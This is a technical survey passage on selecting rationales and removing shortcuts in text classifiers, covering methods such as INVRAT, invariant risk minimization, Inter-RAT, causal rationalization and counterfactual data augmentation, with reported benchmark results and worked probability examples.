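Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, applied INVRAT to toxic language detectors, which often flag harmless tweets that mention a minority or use African American English. The dataset contains about 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets but has no human annotations of vocabulary or dialect, so the researchers inferred the environments from the text.

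For the lexical environments, Chuang and colleagues used a handmade word list to sort the tweets into four groups: those with inoffensive words for minorities (such as "gay" or "Muslim"), those with offensive words for minorities, those with other swear words, and those with none of these. For the dialect environments, they used an existing topic model to sort the tweets into African American English, white-aligned English, Hispanic and other. They trained a separate INVRAT model on each set of environments, using the pretrained language model RoBERTa-base for all three networks and a penalty weight of 10.

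The table shows averages over three runs. F1 measures how well the model classifies tweets, not how well it selects words. The other columns give false positive rates, the percentage of non-toxic tweets in a group that the model flags as toxic.

| Model | F1, all tweets | Inoffensive identity words | Offensive identity words | Swear words | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 91.7 | 8.4 | 81.0 | 63.4 | 16.9 |
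| Classifier with listed words deleted | 90.9 | 18.3 | 78.6 | 61.7 | 18.7 |
| INVRAT, lexical environments | 91.0 | 3.4 | 76.2 | 61.1 | 19.6 |
| INVRAT, dialect environments | 91.0 | 3.4 | 71.4 | 57.9 | 14.0 |

Dialect environments lowered the false positive rate for African American English by about three points, while lexical environments raised it by about as much. Both lowered the rate for inoffensive identity words, whereas deleting the listed words more than doubled it. The figures for offensive identity words are consistent with a group of only about 14 non-toxic tweets, so the drop from 81.0% to 71.4% amounts to one or two tweets and is weak evidence of an effect.

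Overall F1 fell by only 0.7 points, but it fell more among tweets with inoffensive identity words, where the improvement was largest. F1 in this group dropped from 90.1 to 85.5 with lexical environments and to 85.9 with dialect environments. False positives in the group became rarer, so the models must have missed more of the toxic tweets. Chuang and colleagues suggest that chance variation in a small group and labelling problems may be responsible. Their model selection also favoured low false positive rates, because they picked the version with the lowest rate among the saved versions of an INVRAT model with nearly the best F1 on development data. They didn't train a plain RNP model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the gap penalty from that of selecting words at all.

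The lexical environments also have a weakness in theory. The word list determines a tweet's environment, so a rationale that includes the listed word already identifies the environment. The environment-aware predictor then has no advantage, and the gap penalty is zero for the word the method is supposed to drop. If tweets with listed words are more often toxic, leaving the word out can increase the penalty, because the environment then adds information. Dialect is spread over the whole tweet, so a few selected words indicate it less clearly. This may partly explain why the dialect environments worked better.

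The published examples also include what looks like a degenerate selection. When a tweet was easy to recognize as non-toxic, the selector tended to select nothing, and the predictor answered "non-toxic". Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the unstable predictive power of harmless words. But an empty rationale is the same for every tweet, so the selector must have made the classification, and the rationale doesn't show the reader why.

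### Why the pair of passages survives

Even a division that leaves the cause undisturbed may not expose the misleading text. In Chang and colleagues' three-variable example, the overall verdict X₂ escapes the penalty when the selector adds it to the smell passage X₁. If both passages are favourable, then

P(Y = 1 | X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1) = (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.988

If the passages disagree, the probability of a positive label is 0.5. The prior of X₁ doesn't appear in the calculation, because X₁ is already known. The results are therefore the same in both environments, and would be the same in any others that differed only in this prior.

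The pair has lower cross-entropy than X₁ alone but the same accuracy. The passages agree in 82% of reviews, where the guess is right 98.8% of the time. In the remaining 18%, the guess is right half the time, so overall accuracy is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, the same as for X₁ alone. Cross-entropy is lower only because the predictor can assign a higher probability to its guess when the passages agree than when they disagree.

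If the length limit leaves room for both passages, the environments must differ in how the verdict depends on the label. Suppose that the prior of X₁ stays at 0.5 while X₂ agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, the rates of the planted punctuation. If X₁ is favourable and X₂ is not, the label is positive with probability 0.5 in the first environment and

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

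in the second. The pair is no longer invariant, but its gap is only 0.016 nats, half of what X₂ has alone. On pooled data, its prediction loss is 0.252 nats, compared with 0.325 for X₁. The selector's objective prefers X₁ only if λ is above about 4.7. A shortcut is thus harder to remove once the selector has also found the true cause, since the cause makes up for part of the shortcut's instability.

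### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, ask how many environments invariant risk minimization, the general method of Arjovsky and colleagues, needs. In their model, the label determines the averages of some invariant features and of d unstable ones, and the averages of the unstable features differ between environments. All features have Gaussian noise, and the input is a linear mixture of them. They prove that the method recovers the best invariant predictor if there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, under mild conditions, some predictor that uses unstable features also satisfies the method's constraint and has a lower training loss.

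Several unstable features can combine into a stable one. Suppose a review has a taste score and a palate score with equal noise, both positive on average for positive labels and negative for negative ones. For positive labels, the scores average 2 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 2 in the other. Each score changes in reliability, but their sum averages 3 in both environments and has the same noise, so a classifier based on the sum passes the invariance test. Adding a third environment with averages of 1 and 1 would make it fail, and no other combination of the two scores would pass in all three.

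This counterexample applies less directly to rationales because a selector that keeps or drops whole passages can't show the predictor only the sum. If it selects both passages, the best predictor weights them differently in each environment, and the gap penalty can detect this. But a selector that reads the full text could still signal the sum with a code, as in a degenerate selection. For ordinary passages, then, having environments that change every misleading relationship matters more than having many environments.

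For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues reach a harsher conclusion. They construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs close to the training data and all features elsewhere. When there are many unstable features, almost every training example falls in the region where the predictor uses only invariant features, so it incurs practically no penalty. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ordinarily trained classifier, and it is almost always wrong if the unstable correlations are strongly reversed. The theorem shows that the penalty can't rule out such a predictor, but it doesn't show that training would find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that the practical version of the method can miss the right invariances even on very simple problems, and that it is extremely sensitive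 to the training sample.

### Inferring the environments

If the data are not already divided into environments, an algorithm might find a division. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) proposes searching for the assignment of examples to environments that most strongly violates invariance, then training an invariant model on those environments. The search starts from an ordinarily trained model, which ideally has learned the shortcut. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) alternates the two steps, so the invariant model helps form the environments as it trains.

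Lin and colleagues prove that no such method can work in general from texts and labels alone. In their example, a label agrees with feature A in 75% of the pooled data and with feature B in 85%. A may cause the label with constant reliability, while B is an effect whose reliability is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. Or B may be the cause, while the reliability of A varies between 70% and 80%. After pooling, both explanations give the same distribution of A, B and the label. A method that receives only the pooled data must make the same choice in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

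Experiments with images of digits confirmed this. When the digit's shape was the cause and its colour the shortcut, environment inference reached 67.2% test accuracy, about the same as invariant risk minimization with the true environments (66.4%). When colour was the cause and shape the shortcut, it reached 17.8%, compared with 84.7% with the true environments. The method succeeded in the first case because its built-in preference happened to be right.

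Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, learns to divide the data into environments using side information, such as the time or place of an observation. It chooses the division that makes the gap between a shared predictor and separate predictors for each environment as large as possible, while the invariant model learns to keep that gap small. For a classifier that selects features with a fixed mask, they prove that ZIN finds the invariant features if two main conditions hold. The side information must add nothing about the label once the cause is known, and for every misleading feature, some division must change its relationship with the label. The proof also assumes that adding another feature can't remove the penalty on a misleading one, which excludes the pair X₁ and X₂.

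In one test, models had to recognize smiles in celebrity portraits, and smiling correlated with gender in the training data. Ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test environment. ZIN also reached 47.6% with one additional annotation, but it reached 67.3% with seven, such as age group and eyeglasses. Invariant risk minimization reached 75.0% when the researchers supplied environments based on gender. Useful side information can therefore partly replace known environments. For reviews, the date or the product's brand might serve as side information, provided that neither affects the rating except through the selected text.

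### Making environments by swapping the unselected part

New environments can also come from recombining the data. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, do this for graphs, such as molecules, in which the rationale is a subgraph. Their selector divides each graph into a rationale and a remainder. The method then combines the rationale with remainders from other graphs and keeps the original label. Each remainder s defines an environment, and training minimizes

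average over s of R_s + λ · variance over s of R_s

where R_s is the prediction loss when all rationales are paired with s. A true rationale should predict the label equally well whatever accompanies it. In a beer review, this would mean keeping the passage on smell and replacing everything else with text from another review.

The gains were consistent but modest. One test used synthetic graphs with three classes, where a misleading base accompanied the relevant pattern in 90% of training examples. Accuracy on unbiased test graphs rose from 33.6% with ordinary training to 39.9%. Without the variance term it was 37.1%, so more than half the gain came from the recombined data alone. Of the five highest-ranked edges, 19% belonged to the true pattern, compared with at most 15% for the attention and pooling methods tested.

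Swapping depends on the selector already being at least roughly right. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the selector has chosen the misleading part. In the training data, the cause disagrees with the label 25% of the time and the misleading part disagrees 15% of the time. Swapping replaces the cause at random and keeps the misleading part with its label. In the new data, the cause disagrees with the label 50% of the time, which makes it useless, while the misleading part is as reliable as before, so swapping reinforces the selector's mistake. Similarly, if a selector has settled on the taste passage, swapping would replace the smell passage at random and make it useless.

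Their experiments with GREA, a related method that recombines graphs in the same way, are consistent with this analysis. When the cause was the stronger predictor (80% against 60%), GREA reached 82.9% test accuracy, and the same kind of network without recombination reached 83.8%. When the misleading part was stronger (90% against 70%), the figures were 39.0% and 38.3%, far below the 78.4% of an oracle model. In this case, three methods that infer environments scored between 34.8% and 40.1%, and a plain network with ordinary training scored 42.7%.

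Chen and colleagues propose two minimal conditions for learning without given environments. The misleading part's relationship with the label must vary in the training data, and either the cause or the misleading part must be the stronger predictor, with the same one stronger throughout. Their method trains an ordinary classifier, then looks for subgraphs shared by the examples the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. It reached 72.5% in the difficult case. They consider the second condition an answer to Lin and colleagues' impossibility example, but the two explanations in that example each satisfy both conditions and still produce identical pooled data. The method's success must therefore also depend on what the first classifier happens to learn, and their theorem includes a separate assumption about how that classifier divides the data.

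### Text shortcuts when the environments are known

Grunenwald and colleagues found in 2026 that invariant risk minimization can work well on text when the environments are suitable. They tested three ways a shortcut can arise: the label generates the shortcut, as with the planted punctuation; a hidden confounder influences both the label and the shortcut; or selection bias makes certain combinations of label and text more common in the training data. The shortcut's strength differed between two training environments, for instance 70% and 90% agreement with the label, and its direction was reversed in the test data. Each table cell gives test accuracy for ordinary training, followed by invariant risk minimization.

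| Origin of the shortcut | Helpfulness of book reviews | Topic of news articles | Genre of film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the label | 11.7% / 67.2% | 41.7% / 79.8% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
| Hidden confounder | 50.1% / 63.8% | 24.4% / 69.9% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4% / 72.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

Invariant risk minimization won in all nine cases, so its success didn't depend on one particular origin. However, it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data where the shortcut still held. When the shortcut was equally strong in both environments, there was no instability to detect, and the method behaved like ordinary training. A small difference in strength often helped somewhat, and larger differences tended to help more. The method also remained largely stable when the researchers added label noise that weakened the genuine signal, while ordinary training relied increasingly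 on the shortcut.

Two further tests used less artificial shortcuts. In short biographies, gender predicted profession 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the association reversed at test time. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. The gain was larger for similar professions (28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones (58.4% to 85.3%), probably because other words already distinguish dissimilar professions such as rapper and nurse.

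The other test inserted actors' names into film reviews, using Morgan Freeman to signal a positive review and Adam Sandler a negative one. Ordinary training reached 87.0% accuracy when the name matched the label and 57.4% when it contradicted the label. With a penalty weight of 100, the figures were 72.6% and 67.1%, but accuracy on reviews without inserted names fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weight of 10 preserved overall test accuracy but recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost to misleading names.

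These experiments are more favourable to invariance than rationale training is. Grunenwald and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a linear layer on top, which leaves little room for the non-linear solutions that Rosenfeld and colleagues describe. They used no selector, so codes could not arise. They also knew each shortcut and built the environments around it. In earlier work that they review, invariance helped much less when the environments came from natural divisions of the data. On a large benchmark of real-world shifts, it had no consistent advantage over ordinary training. In a study of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it brought little benefit when the environments were text genres, but results improved when the environments were made to differ in how common a known bias was.

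## Causal intervention and counterfactual rationales

If no division of the data into environments exposes a shortcut, a method needs another source of causal information. Four methods try to find one using a single dataset. Inter-RAT uses a formula from causal inference to remove the influence of a confounder. Causal rationalization checks whether the prediction changes when a selected word is missing. Shortcut discovery compares a model's selections with a small set of human-marked rationales. Iterative counterfactual data augmentation rewrites training texts so that misleading passages stop predicting the label.

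### The do-operator and backdoor adjustment

Causal inference distinguishes between observing a variable and setting it. In the example with the reputable beer brand, P(Y = 1 | T = 1) is the probability of a positive smell label among reviews whose taste passage T is favourable. It is 0.756, because the taste passage is a clue to the brand. The do-operator denotes setting a variable, so P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) is the probability of a positive label if someone wrote a favourable taste passage into every review, whatever the beer. A passage inserted this way would carry no information about the brand.

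If the data record the confounder C, the backdoor adjustment gives this probability without anyone having to edit reviews:

P(Y | do(T)) = Σ_c P(Y | T, c) · P(c)

*Towards Out-of-Distribution Sequential Event Prediction* (2022) sets out the derivation in three steps. First, the law of total probability splits the left side into one term for each value c, weighted by P(c | do(T)). Second, this weight equals P(c), because setting the taste passage doesn't change the brand. Third, for a given brand, setting the passage and observing it give the same distribution of labels. Ordinary conditioning has the same terms but weights them by P(c | T).

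In the example, the smell label is positive with probability 0.82 for a reputable brand and 0.18 for any other, whatever the taste passage. Among reviews with a favourable taste passage, 90% concern reputable brands, so the probability of a positive label is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756. The adjustment replaces these weights with the overall shares of reputable and other brands, both 50%, which gives 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.5. This result is the same for any taste passage, so taste has no effect on the smell label. For a favourable smell passage, the probability is 0.9 with or without the adjustment.

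*Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (2016) states the usual condition for the adjustment to work, the backdoor criterion. The adjustment variables must block every backdoor path, meaning every connection to the outcome that starts with an arrow into the variable being set, such as taste ← brand → smell → label. None of these variables may be an effect of the variable being set. If the confounder is missing from the data, the sum can't be computed, and *Causal reasoning in typical computer vision tasks* (2023) recommends the front-door adjustment instead, which uses a variable that transmits the effect.

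### How Inter-RAT intervenes

In *Interventional Rationalization*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply the backdoor adjustment to selecting rationales. Their motivating example is a fatal fight for which the correct charge is manslaughter. Intentional homicide is the more common charge, and words about violence and death usually accompany it. A model can reach high accuracy by relying on those words and ignoring the ones that show negligence.

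Their causal graph contains the text X, the rationale Z, the label Y and a confounder C. They call C the context prior, and it stands for whatever determines which words occur in a text. Arrows run from C to the other three variables, from X to Z, and from Z to Y. This creates two backdoor paths, X ← C → Z and Z ← C → Y. To block the first, the selector should follow

P(Z | do(X)) = Σ_c P(Z | X, c) · P(c)

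instead of P(Z | X). No dataset records the context prior, so Yue and colleagues use the set of labels in its place, on the grounds that the labels are partly observed effects of C. The selector then works as follows:

1. Each label i has a vector c_i and a frequency P(c_i), which the researchers calculate before training.
2. For each token, the selector compares the token's encoding e with all the label vectors. A softmax turns the similarities into weights λ_i that add up to 1.
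3. The selector combines the encoding with the weighted label vectors and computes the probabilities of keeping and dropping the token:

P(keep or drop | do(X)) ≈ softmax( W₁e + W₂ Σ_i λ_i c_i P(c_i) )

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. The exact adjustment computes one softmax per label and averages the results. Inter-RAT instead averages the inputs and applies a single softmax, which takes less computation but only approximates the exact average. For example, if two equally common labels gave a token selection probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the exact average would be 0.70 and the approximation 0.75.

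The second intervention deals with a problem that the sparsity penalty causes. In the review "He thinks this beer smells great and tastes terrific," the proper rationale for smell is "smells great". If the target level is 50%, the selector must find five tokens and may add "and tastes terrific", which gives the predictor a shortcut along with the real reason. Inter-RAT therefore makes the predictor estimate P(Y | do(Z)), using the same construction with the rationale's encoding in place of the token's. This may change how much weight the predictor gives the extra words, but the reader still sees them in the rationale.

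### Labels as a stand-in for the confounder

The real confounder remains unobserved, and the labels are a doubtful substitute. In the graph, the label is an effect of the rationale, so adjusting for it in the second intervention violates the backdoor criterion. Taken literally, the adjustment would remove all influence of the rationale, because once the label is known, the rationale adds no information about it and the sum reduces to the overall label frequency P(Y). Inter-RAT avoids this result because it never conditions on the true label of a text. It only mixes label vectors into its calculations, so it follows the formula only loosely.

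Even a legitimate proxy removes only part of the confounding. Suppose the beer data lack the brand but include a price category that agrees with the brand's reputation 90% of the time. Adjusting for price gives P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) ≈ 0.656, which is closer to the correct 0.5 than the unadjusted 0.756 but leaves about 60% of the error.

It is also unclear what the first intervention could change. A trained selector computes its mask from the text and random sampling noise. No third variable acts on both the text and the mask, so P(Z | X) and P(Z | do(X)) are the same for a given selector. The confounder affects the selector only through the training data. Inter-RAT trains on the same data as RNP with the same loss, and adds no penalty for a selector that picks the taste passage or signals the class with hyphens.

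The weights λ_i are a further reason for doubt because they give more influence to the labels that a token resembles, which partly restores the dependence on the text that the adjustment is meant to remove. Yue and colleagues keep this dependence deliberately because they consider it useful for prediction. They also compare Inter-RAT with NeurJudge, a legal model that uses descriptions of the charges to make predictions, and find that the two differ mainly in the factor P(c_i). They take this as a sign that NeurJudge approximates a causal intervention, but it could equally mean that Inter-RAT gains from extra label information rather than from removing a confounder.

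The substitution also requires a finite set of discrete labels, which continuous beer ratings don't provide. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest instrumental variables as a possible alternative.

### Inter-RAT's results and ablations

The main test uses correlated BeerAdvocate. The table gives rationale F1 at three sparsity levels. DARE, an earlier method from the same group, disentangles the rationale from the rest of the text.

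| Aspect | Sparsity | RNP | INVRAT | DARE | Inter-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10% | 23.6 | 36.2 | 51.3 | 54.6 |
| Appearance | 20% | 42.0 | 62.8 | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| Appearance | 30% | 30.5 | 53.4 | 58.1 | 60.8 |
| Aroma | 10% | 37.6 | 40.1 | 47.5 | 51.1 |
| Aroma | 20% | 43.5 | 37.5 | 49.3 | 52.8 |
| Aroma | 30% | 36.4 | 33.8 | 44.2 | 49.6 |
| Palate | 10% | 24.0 | 39.5 | 38.4 | 40.2 |
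| Palate | 20% | 27.8 | 33.5 | 33.8 | 36.4 |
| Palate | 30% | 22.6 | 32.3 | 30.8 | 32.8 |

Inter-RAT has the highest score in every row. Its lead over INVRAT averages 10.5 points on appearance and 14.0 on aroma, but only 1.4 on palate. INVRAT's results depend on how the data are divided, and the division that Chang and colleagues used was not available. Inter-RAT leads DARE by 1.1 to 5.4 points.

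In one ablation, Yue and colleagues remove the second intervention and measure how accurately the model classifies palate reviews as the sparsity level rises from 10% to 100%. The two versions perform similarly at low levels, but at higher levels the full model keeps improving while the reduced version improves slowly and sometimes gets worse. They conclude that the second intervention counteracts shortcuts. But their development reviews contain the same correlations as the training reviews, so shortcuts still improve accuracy on them, and the full model's higher accuracy doesn't show that it has stopped using shortcuts.

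In a second ablation, Yue and colleagues replaced the true label frequencies with 50% each. Positive appearance reviews outnumber negative ones by about 20 to 1 according to the paper, though its training counts (202,385 and 12,897) give about 16 to 1. Using equal frequencies lowered rationale F1 for both classes, which Yue and colleagues take as evidence that the true frequencies matter for the adjustment and don't merely favour the majority class. However, only 14 of the annotated appearance reviews are negative, too few to support a conclusion about that class.

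On film reviews, where human annotators marked about 6.5% of the text as rationales, Inter-RAT reached a rationale F1 of 35.7, compared with 24.1 for RNP, 28.3 for INVRAT and 34.9 for the best competitor. With the pretrained language model BERT as encoder, Inter-RAT scored 36.5 and RNP 32.6. Inter-RAT's advantage over RNP with BERT came entirely from higher recall (43.1% compared with 26.1%), as its precision was lower (31.7% compared with 43.4%).

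The legal test uses 134,739 Chinese criminal cases from the CAIL dataset. Inter-RAT predicted the charge correctly in 89.4% of cases, compared with 85.1% for RNP, 85.4% for INVRAT and 89.9% for NeurJudge, which gives no rationales. In one case, a student hit another with a bottle, and the victim died of a heart attack in hospital. RNP predicted intentional homicide. INVRAT and Inter-RAT both predicted manslaughter, but only Inter-RAT's rationale included the finding about the heart attack.

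The dataset has no marked rationales, so three annotators trained in law and computer science rated the rationales of 100 cases from 1 to 5 for usefulness, completeness and fluency. Inter-RAT averaged 4.29, ahead of DARE (4.22), ChatGPT (4.14), INVRAT (3.57) and RNP (3.49). DARE scored slightly higher on usefulness, 4.57 against 4.52, although the paper claims that Inter-RAT beats DARE on all three ratings. Together, the results show that Inter-RAT selects better rationales than RNP, but the comparison with DARE suggests that a method can achieve most of the gain without backdoor adjustment.

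### Necessary and sufficient words

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, ask for each selected word whether the label would have been different without it. They imagine a labeller who marks the important words of a text X, then chooses the label from those words alone. The marks form the selection M. Let Y(M = m) be the label that the text would have received if the selection had been m.

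Two properties make a selection a good explanation. It is sufficient if introducing it would produce the label where both were absent, and necessary if changing it would change the label. The probability of necessity and sufficiency combines the two:

PNS = P( Y(M ≠ m) ≠ y and Y(M = m) = y | X = x )

With r selected tokens, there are 2^r − 1 ways to change the selection, too many to test. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a conditional version for a single token. Let m⁽ʲ⁾ be the selection m with only the choice for token j reversed. Then

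CPNS_j = P( Y(M = m) = y and Y(M = m⁽ʲ⁾) ≠ y | X = x )

To score a whole rationale, they take the geometric mean of these values over the selected tokens, because a plain product of probabilities would give longer rationales lower scores.

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so the definition needs assumptions that connect it to measurable quantities. Consistency means that the observed label is the one belonging to the actual selection. Ignorability means that, given the text, the selection is independent of the possible labels, so the text must contain everything that influences both. Monotonicity means that reversing a correct choice can never turn a wrong label into the right one. Under all three assumptions,

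CPNS_j = P(Y = y | M = m, X = x) − P(Y = y | M = m⁽ʲ⁾, X = x)

Without monotonicity, this difference is only a lower bound on CPNS_j, and the bound is zero if the difference is negative. Suppose the label is y with probability 0.9 when the token is selected and 0.6 when it isn't. Then CPNS_j is exactly 0.3 with monotonicity, but can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.4 without it.

In a simulation, two correlated variables determine the label, and a third is a noisy copy of the first. All three variables together predict the label as accurately as the two causes alone, but the two causes have the highest average lower bound.

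### Training with counterfactual rationales

To estimate the two probabilities, the method runs the predictor twice, once on the selected rationale and once on a counterfactual rationale with one selected token removed. Testing every token would be slow, so the method draws a random sample of selected tokens, equal in number to 5% of the text length. The loss is

average of [ H_c(Y, Ŷ) + λ · δ(M) − μ · mean over sampled j of log(CPNS_j + 1) ]

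where δ(M) is a sparsity penalty and μ is 0.1. The method uses the lower bound for CPNS_j. The added 1 prevents the logarithm from becoming infinitely negative when the bound is zero. Zhang and colleagues state that this constant doesn't influence the optimization, but it changes which rationales the loss favours. One useless token makes the geometric mean zero. In the loss, by contrast, a rationale whose two tokens have values of 0.5 and 0 scores about the same as one with 0.22 for both.

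The larger difficulty is that the definition concerns the labeller's decision, but the data contain only one label per text and do not record what the labeller would have decided after marking other words. The estimate therefore uses the predictor's output instead, and the predictor may have learned a shortcut.

In the beer brand example, we can treat each passage as a single token and assume that the predictor gives correct probabilities even when a passage is missing. For a positive review with favourable passages, the smell passage alone has a value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the taste passage alone has 0.756 − 0.5 = 0.256. If the rationale contains both, taste adds nothing once smell is known, so its value is zero and the criterion discourages adding it to smell. But the criterion still favours taste over uninformative words, so a selector that has settled on taste can get stuck there, as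 with RNP.

Degenerate selections score even higher. If the selector uses a hyphen to signal an unfavourable smell passage, the label is negative with probability 0.9 when the hyphen is present and 0.1 when it is absent. In a negative review, the hyphen therefore has a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, twice that of the smell passage. The value is high because the estimate measures only how much the predictor depends on the selected text, and the predictor does depend on the hyphen.

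### Planted punctuation and health records

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used beer reviews of at most 120 tokens and had each model select 10% of the text. VIB, an information bottleneck model, has the same sparsity penalty as their model but no causal term, so it serves as an ablation. Adding the causal term raised rationale F1 from 26.8 to 28.0 on appearance, from 30.1 to 39.0 on aroma and from 23.6 to 26.5 on palate. Only the gain on aroma is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

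They also repeated Chang and colleagues' planted-punctuation test, this time on beer reviews. The planted mark matched the label with probability 0.8 in the training and validation reviews, and they left the test reviews unchanged. FR (folded rationalization) is a model whose selector and predictor share one encoder. The last column for each aspect gives the percentage of planted marks the model selected on validation data.

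| Model | Aroma: accuracy | F1 | Marks selected | Palate: accuracy | F1 | Marks selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 79.0 | 18.4 | 97.4 | 72.0 | 18.6 | 55.7 |
| VIB | 80.2 | 20.1 | 97.6 | 75.2 | 21.6 | 23.2 |
| INVRAT | 84.0 | 27.9 | 40.3 | 76.5 | 22.5 | 7.2 |
| FR | 84.5 | 27.0 | 41.2 | 76.2 | 21.7 | 11.6 |
| FR, half the training | 78.0 | 39.0 | not reported | 76.3 | 32.6 | not reported |
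| Causal rationalization | 85.0 | 37.8 | 37.9 | 73.0 | 23.8 | 3.0 |

Causal rationalization selected the planted punctuation marks least often, but on the aroma aspect it still selected more than a third of them. INVRAT selected them almost as rarely, even though its environments were built from estimated aspect ratings and the punctuation rule was apparently the same in every environment.

FR's results with half the training weaken the case for the causal term. FR's rationales improved greatly when Zhang and colleagues shortened its training or lowered its learning rate. With each of the three alternative settings, FR beat causal rationalization on F1 for both aspects, though with lower accuracy on aroma. On palate, FR with half the training also had better accuracy. Without planted marks, retuned FR again scored higher on palate (31.8 against 26.5), but causal rationalization scored higher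 on appearance and aroma. Differences in tuning can therefore matter as much as the causal term.

The criterion is also an imperfect guide to good selections. Causal rationalization has the highest estimated values on test data, as expected, since it was trained to raise them. FR has the lowest values, yet it selected far fewer planted marks than RNP or VIB.

The health-record experiment used insurance claims from 10,000 patients with geographic atrophy, an eye disease, and 30,000 patients with only risk factors for it. Each patient had 100 to 150 records, and the models selected 5% of them. Causal rationalization ranked a patient with the disease above one without it 84.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for RNP, 84.0% for VIB and 84.2% for FR. These differences are mostly within the variation between runs. No medical experts annotated the records, so the claim of better explanations rests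 on examples. For one patient, the model selected visual field defects, an irregular heartbeat and diabetes, all of which the researchers describe as known risk factors.

### Learning shortcuts from a few marked rationales

A small number of human annotations can reveal shortcuts that the predictor can't detect. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that people have marked the rationales in 25% of the training texts. The method first trains an ordinary RNP model on the unmarked texts, then applies it to the marked ones. Any token that the model selects but the annotators didn't mark is a potential shortcut, and the method keeps only runs of three or more such tokens. In a negative film review, the model selected "received a lukewarm response on review sites", which correlates with bad films but isn't a reason to dislike one.

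There are two ways to use these shortcuts in training. The simpler version adds a penalty

L_unif = D_KL( U ‖ Q(Y | shortcut) )

where U gives every label the same probability and Q is the predictor's output. The penalty is zero when the predictor treats the shortcut as uninformative. Because one predictor handles marked and unmarked texts, it should also ignore similar shortcuts in the unmarked ones.

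The other version estimates shortcuts in texts without annotations. An additional predictor learns to predict labels from the known shortcuts, and in doing so forms an internal representation of them. A second network, the imitator, learns to produce the same representation from the whole text. The imitator is then frozen and generates a virtual shortcut representation for each unannotated text. Training pushes predictions from this representation towards equal probabilities for all labels.

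The method also uses the known shortcuts to create more training data. It replaces them with random tokens or tokens of similar meaning and keeps the rest of the text and its label. The table gives rationale F1 on five datasets from the ERASER benchmark, a collection of tasks with human-marked rationales.

| Model | Films | MultiRC | BoolQ | Evidence Inference | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same annotations, no shortcut terms | 30.4 | 55.4 | 43.0 | 25.1 | 40.7 |
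| Shortcut discovery, penalty | 33.2 | 56.2 | 47.6 | 26.8 | 46.6 |
| Shortcut discovery, virtual shortcuts | 34.6 | 57.0 | 43.8 | 31.3 | 47.0 |
| Virtual shortcuts and both kinds of new data | 37.4 | 53.1 | 49.1 | 33.4 | 48.5 |
| Information bottleneck, same share of annotations | 28.2 | 54.0 | 19.2 | 10.8 | 63.9 |
| AT-BMC, all annotations | 40.2 | 61.1 | 52.1 | 18.6 | 71.1 |

Both versions beat the model without shortcut terms on all five datasets, but on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the information bottleneck model did much better with the same share of annotations. The additional data helped on four datasets, but on MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, they lowered the penalty version's F1 from 56.2 to 40.3. Increasing the share of annotations improved results on MultiRC only up to 15%, after which they declined. Yue and colleagues also added the penalty to AT-BMC, a fully supervised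 model, and raised its F1 on film reviews from 40.2 to 43.2, so knowing which text to ignore can be useful even when every training text has a marked rationale.

The definition of a shortcut is rather broad, however. A selected phrase that the annotators did not mark may be neutral text next to the real reason, or a second valid reason that they left out. If it is a valid reason, the penalty teaches the predictor to ignore genuine evidence. The definition also misses some shortcuts. It requires three consecutive tokens, so a single hyphen that signals the class would never count.

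### Rewriting the selected passage

*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* does not require annotated rationales. It starts with an RNP model that selects whole sentences. For each training text, the method flips the label and replaces the selected passage with one that fits the new label. It then trains a new selector on the original and new texts together, and repeats the process with this better selector.

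Suppose the review "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." has a positive label for smell. If the selector picks the first sentence, the counterfactual review is "This beer smells terrible. It tastes fantastic." with a negative label. Positive taste now appears with both labels, so it no longer predicts them. If the selector picks the second sentence instead, the counterfactual is "This beer smells great. It tastes terrible." with a negative label, and positive smell no longer predicts the label.

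The beer brand example shows how many selector mistakes the method can tolerate. If the selector is wrong in a share α of the reviews, smell agrees with the label with probability 0.9 − 0.4α in the combined data, and taste agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.256α. Before the rewriting, smell carries 0.23 nats more information about the label than taste does. The rewriting increases this difference only if α is below about 18%.

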